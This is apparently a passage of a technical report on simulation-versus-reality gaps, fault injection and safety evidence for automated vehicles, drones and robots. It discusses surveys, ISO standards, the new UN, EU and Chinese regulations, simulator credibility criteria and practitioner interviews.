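The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers rarely trace a difference between simulation and reality from the sensor to the test outcome. They selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications; 179 tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it. Although 132 studies compared simulation directly with reality, many compared only one part of the system.

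The survey groups the measurements into four families.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle movement and response to commands | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 of the 235 studies used measurements from at least two families. Nine used at least three, and three used all four. Comparing images alone can show that simulated fog looks realistic, but not whether the vehicle brakes in time. If a study only counts crashes, it can find that simulation and reality disagree without explaining why. Only eight studies reported how often a system passed its tests or had to be disengaged.

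Even measurements from all four families don't show that one difference caused another. Making an image more realistic may have no effect on the driving, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the van barely stops in time. The Munich ablation addressed this by replacing one part of the system and repeating the drive.

The real data used for comparison are also often incomplete. In 49 studies, the comparison had real surroundings and sensor data but did not include vehicle control. Only 50 made a comparison with real surroundings, sensing and control that included an experiment with a physical vehicle or other hardware. The survey classified no study as mainly about the localization gap, although seven dealt with estimates of the vehicle's position. The literature therefore contains little guidance on how far simulated satellite or map-matching errors carry over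 to real cars.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend separating routine scenarios from those close to the limit between pass and fail, and publishing paired simulated and physical runs in a table with all four combinations of pass and fail, as the rover study did. Such a table shows false alarms and false confidence separately, while an overall agreement rate does not distinguish them. In the rover study, simulated and physical results agreed in 74 percent of comparisons, but nearly all of the disagreements were false confidence.

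The survey covers peer-reviewed research on automated driving published in English since 2018, so it leaves out manufacturers' unpublished tests and most work on drones and robot arms. Its categories don't separate healthy sensors from faulty ones, so its totals can't show how many comparisons included a fault.

### Neural rendering and learned world models

Neural rendering reconstructs a real place from recorded images and draws it from new viewpoints. A learned world model generates the next sensor data from earlier data and the vehicle's actions. Both can make simulated data look more like real recordings. Six studies in the survey used neural rendering, and more used other kinds of image generator.

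More realistic images could help prevent false alarms like those in Munich, where a network that had learned from real images failed all five simulated runs. If the simulated van can't complete its turn with a clean lens, a test with a muddy lens provides little information. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that generated images can contain errors or invented details and take longer to compute, and that they leave the actuation gap unchanged. They add in a later survey that a real and a synthetic image can look alike to people and still produce different responses inside a neural network.

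The benefit for faulty sensors is less certain. A reconstruction based on clean recordings produces a clean image, so the tester still has to add mud on the lens with a separate fault model. The reconstruction may make the street look more realistic without improving the mud. A generator could learn the effect of mud from images taken through dirty lenses, but recordings from faulty sensors are scarce. Weather chambers can supply real fog for training, though only over short distances.

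Faults can also send the vehicle to places the recordings do not cover. The car that recorded the street probably stayed in its lane. If the van drifts onto the pavement after a camera failure, the program has to draw a view that no camera recorded, and its errors may be largest just before a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey that a learned simulator may match its recordings and still be inaccurate once the driving system leaves the recorded path. They recommend testing new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. For sensors to agree during fault injection, fog should affect both the camera and the LiDAR, while mud on the camera should leave the LiDAR data unchanged.

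A tester who uses a world model also has to keep the fault out of the data the model uses to generate the next scene. If the injector puts a muddy image back into that data, the model might treat the mud as part of the street or gradually remove it. It is safer to keep a clean copy of each image for the world model and alter only the copy sent to the driving software.

To check whether a generated environment works for a particular fault, testers need four sets of runs, with and without the fault in both simulation and reality. Suppose the real van completes 98 percent of its turns with a clean lens and 80 percent with mud on it, while the simulated van completes 97 and 95 percent. The simulator is accurate for the clean lens but underestimates the harm from mud, showing a drop of 2 percentage points instead of 18. Testers who compared only the clean runs would miss this error.

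## When test results count as safety evidence

If a simulator passes this check, meaning that mud harms the simulated van about as much as the real one, the manufacturer can use simulated runs as evidence of how the van copes with mud. Those runs don't show how it copes with a frozen image or an icy road, because the check included neither.

Manufacturers combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its main claim, for example that the van can deliver parcels in a certain town without unreasonable risk, is too broad to test. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until test results or analyses can support each one. Some draw the claims and evidence as a tree, in a format called goal structuring notation.

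### What has to accompany a result

A manufacturer may report that its van lost the camera image in 300 simulated turns and never hit anyone. An assessor can't tell from this what the van would do on the road. The table shows what the safety case would have to add.

| Part of the argument | Example for the van |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the front camera sends no images for up to 1.5 seconds during a right turn at up to 18 km/h, the van hits a pedestrian in fewer than 1 percent of cases |
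| Fault list and its source | Gaps of 0.1 to 1.5 seconds, as often as each length occurs in the fleet's logs |
| Validity of the rig | The van's own computer ran the software, and the simulated and real vans stopped at nearly the same point in matched track tests |
| Untested remainder | Longer gaps, frozen images, rain, darkness and simultaneous faults in two sensors |

If the 300 runs were independent and random, they support the 1 percent limit with 95 percent confidence, but only for the gaps on the list. If one in ten gaps in the logs lasts longer than 1.5 seconds, the tests don't cover those gaps. The manufacturer could test longer gaps, or make the van stop after one second without an image and test that response.

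What hasn't been tested can also limit when and where the van may drive. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to drive itself, including roads, speeds, weather and light. If nobody has tested camera gaps at night, the manufacturer can exclude night driving from the ODD until somebody has.

DriveFI's list of critical faults came from a search for failures. It could help show that engineers found a weakness and that their repair works in those cases, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Engineers should therefore decide which claim they want to support before they choose the tests. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle for the safety argument that starts from the vehicle's requirements.

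### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate hazards caused by malfunctions on a scale from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well people could control the hazard. The standard lists fault injection as a method for testing hardware, software and the integrated system, mainly to check that safety mechanisms work. For hardware safety mechanisms, it recommends fault injection at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. A company that uses other methods has to justify them.

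The standard also sets targets for random hardware faults. At level D, faults that can directly cause the hazard and aren't covered by any safety mechanism should make up at most 1 percent of the hardware's total failure rate. Suppose a camera loses its image 90 times per billion hours and freezes 10 times, and its monitor catches every loss but no freezes. A tester who injects 50 faults of each kind will find that the monitor catches half of them, but it would catch 90 percent of the faults that occur in use, because losses are more common than freezes. If a freeze can cause a crash, the uncovered 10 percent is ten times the level D limit. Testers therefore need the failure rates as well as the injection results to tell whether the hardware meets the target.

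Under ISO 21448, which applies when nothing has broken, developers must identify the system's limitations and the triggering conditions that expose them. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, improve the system or restrict its use. They test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. For a glare test, the safety case should therefore state how often the van meets such glare and which weakness the glare exposes.

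Deliberate manipulation falls under separate cybersecurity rules, including ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155.

### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two closely related regulations on automated driving systems under two treaties. One of them, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each member is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A member that decides it can't do so notifies the UN forum.

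UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, covers type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's members six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an effective date about one month after the June vote, which doesn't fit this procedure.

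Both regulations rely heavily on the safety case. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said in March that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Similarly, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft global regulation said the system's driving must not cause a collision but set no numerical performance targets. Manufacturers therefore have to choose how much mud or how many lost camera frames to test, and defend those choices.

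Manufacturers can't leave sensor faults out, however. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a requirement that the scenarios cover "the appropriate nominal, critical, and failure situations". In a failure situation, a fault, for example in a sensor or computer, compromises the system's ability to drive. Manufacturers also have to include scenarios in which the system must start a fallback response, such as stopping at the roadside. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, for example through redundancy or by switching off some functions.

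Manufacturers have to set metrics and targets for covering the ODD, and assessors consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. The van's manufacturer might simulate 10,000 camera gaps, reproduce a few dozen on a track and use public roads to estimate how often gaps occur. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes passages that require more than a mileage total but don't rule out mileage as supporting evidence. Its conclusion that miles driven are not evidence goes further than those passages do.

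Regulation 185 still has gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a paper dated 30 September in which the United Kingdom identified requirements with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan has proposed a review of how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. If an injected fault makes such a system lose track of a pedestrian, an assessor can't check at which internal step this happened.

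### EU and Chinese rules

Since 2022, an EU type-approval regulation has required the driving systems of fully automated vehicles to detect malfunctions that affect their driving and respond safely. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer selects relevant scenarios from a prescribed list, while the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can request additional scenarios.

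One new provision lets a car continue its trip after a temporary position error makes it appear to have left its permitted area, once it has confirmed that it is still inside. Testers could inject a brief position error near the boundary to see whether the car resumes correctly. They should also try a lasting error, since a car that resumes too readily might keep driving based on a false position.

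China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 automation. Level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over when asked, while a Level 4 system handles its own fallback within its ODD. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* dates the standard's publication to 30 July 2026, although Xiao (肖) reported August. Both give 1 July 2027 as the effective date.

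*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, summarises the industry ministry's description of the standard. The manufacturer must provide a safety file, and the system must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human. Assessors review the file and carry out confirmation tests. Third-party testing follows separate national standards for tracks, roads and simulation.

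The summary doesn't list sensor faults or severity levels. But the ministry says the standard covers the core technical requirements of the UN global regulation, so manufacturers will probably have to provide evidence on failures. China is also preparing guidance on testing end-to-end systems, with public comments open until 10 December 2026.

### How authorities judge a simulator

A virtual toolchain is the set of linked programs and models that produces a simulated result. The EU's 2022 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, contains criteria for judging such results. They cover five properties:

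- **Capability:** what the toolchain can simulate, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how closely its output matches measured data.
- **Correctness:** whether its code and input data are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the ODD and the assessment.

A toolchain can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, it may predict the van's braking distance to within a few centimetres but be unfit for testing the effects of mud on the camera, because its camera model doesn't include a lens surface.

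Earlier UN regulations on emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance accept virtual tests. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* states that these must be validated against physical tests at the same facility. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that UN guidelines call for manufacturers to justify any use of a simulator beyond the scenarios in which they have validated it. For example, if engineers have compared real and simulated fog at visibilities of 50 and 100 metres, they can fairly easily defend a claim about 70 metres, but a claim about 15 metres needs a further argument because echoes from the fog itself may begin to hide the target.

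Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, also combines virtual tests with physical checks. Its procedure permits idealised perception, meaning the simulator gives the driving software correct object positions. A car whose camera fails in light rain could therefore earn full marks in the virtual tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that an assessment that permits idealised perception doesn't establish robust perception.

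*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises current credibility assessments, including the EU's, for relying largely on what developers report about their own models. Outsiders have few ways to verify those reports, which is a particular problem when the model comes from a supplier. A vehicle maker might buy a fog model from one company and a camera model from another, each with good test results. If the camera model sets its exposure before the fog model changes the image, the combined simulation will be wrong even though both models passed their tests. The paper therefore argues for methods that assess how each model affects the assembled simulation.

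### Drones and robots

Some drone rules require fault tests more directly than the car regulations do. To certify Matternet's M2 delivery drone in 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration required the manufacturer to show by test that a probable failure would not cause a loss of control or take the drone outside its permitted area. The failures to consider included propulsion, the control link, satellite positioning and flight-control parts with no backup. Each test had to take place in the most critical phase and mode of flight. The criteria would cover a gyroscope with no backup, but they did not include a set of false readings like the seven that Khan and colleagues injected.

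SORA, a risk assessment method used in Europe for higher-risk drone flights, requires that no probable failure take the drone outside its planned operating volume.

For industrial robots, the relevant standards are ISO 10218, which covers the robots themselves, and ISO 13849, which covers the parts of control systems that perform safety functions, such as an emergency stop. ISO 13849 lists faults such as short circuits and sticking valves, along with the conditions under which engineers may exclude a fault. Its validation procedure includes tests with simulated faults. These lists give testers a documented starting point, which they lack for most learned robot policies. But an arm with a reliable emergency stop can still knock over glasses when its wrist camera freezes, because the policy that moves the arm is separate from the stop function.

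### What practitioners do

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The participants judged a simulator by the purpose of the test, so one that was adequate for planning or control could be unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. A researcher at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer said that software simulation can support some claims about a function's behaviour, but that hardware failures and delays require hardware- or vehicle-in-the-loop tests.

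This agrees with the EU's fitness-for-purpose criterion and with the model-car experiments in Munich, where the rendered sensor data caused more problems than the car's movement. Another participant said that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it for the vehicle's computer. A safety case that includes tests of the original network therefore needs evidence that the compressed version responds to the same faults in the same way.

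Companies' practice matches the new rules less closely when they decide whether they have tested enough. Regulation 185 calls for coverage metrics and targets. Participants used such measures, but two also relied on engineering experience where the limit was unclear, and two said time and resources affected how much they tested. One company released its system in stages, with mileage targets. No participant reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage was sufficient. A participant who used goal structuring notation said it helped organise the evidence but did not settle what counted as "safe enough".

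A system tester in China described intermittent critical failures that were hard to reproduce, and the participants knew of no good general solution. Fault injection can help if the vehicle's logs record what the sensors delivered, because engineers can then replay the same gap or false reading on a test rig. But another participant had trouble obtaining complete logs.

Song and colleagues interviewed only nine people, seven of them recruited through existing contacts, so the study shows how some companies reason about evidence but not how common each practice is. The interviews covered testing in general, so they don't show how many companies inject sensor faults.

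### Manufacturers' evidence and independent tests

Manufacturers have good reasons to produce most of the evidence themselves. They can read the software's internal data, know which sensor should take over when another fails, and can repeat a large set of tests after every update. A public authority could hardly run tens of thousands of tests for each new version. Developers could also tune their software to a fixed official test. If they know that the camera will go black for two seconds at a certain junction, they can prepare for that case and neglect other faults, such as frozen images.

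But the manufacturer also chooses the faults, the simulator and the definition of failure, and it has a financial interest in the result. In the interview with Xiao, Sifakis said that the US practice of relying on manufacturers' published statistics leaves no clear rules for how they prove safety. He prefers China's approach of setting rules and testing for compliance, although he accepts that it may slow the technology. A participant in Song and colleagues' study complained that companies rarely publish comparable results, sensor configurations or test procedures, so outsiders can't compare their systems.

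Independent tests also have weaknesses. Two interview participants said a vehicle may repeat a certification test after failing it. If a van has a 50 percent chance of passing on each attempt and gets three attempts without repair, it has an 87.5 percent chance of passing at least once. Assessors should therefore record every attempt and ask what changed between them.

Under the UN draft, assessors could base confirmatory tests on scenarios from the safety case and run them virtually, according to an April 2026 explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If they use the manufacturer's own toolchain, a flaw in its fog model will affect both the original result and the confirmation. Such a test can reveal a misreported result, but it can't show that the simulated fog is realistic.

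An authority can learn more from a few physical tests if the manufacturer has to predict the results first. Suppose a safety case predicts that a van will cope with 98 percent of the faults on a list, and the authority randomly picks 20 of them to test on a track. If the van passes all 20, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. But if it fails four, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a van with a 2 percent failure rate would do that badly less than once in a thousand trials of 20 faults. The authority would then have reason to doubt the manufacturer's other simulated results for those faults.
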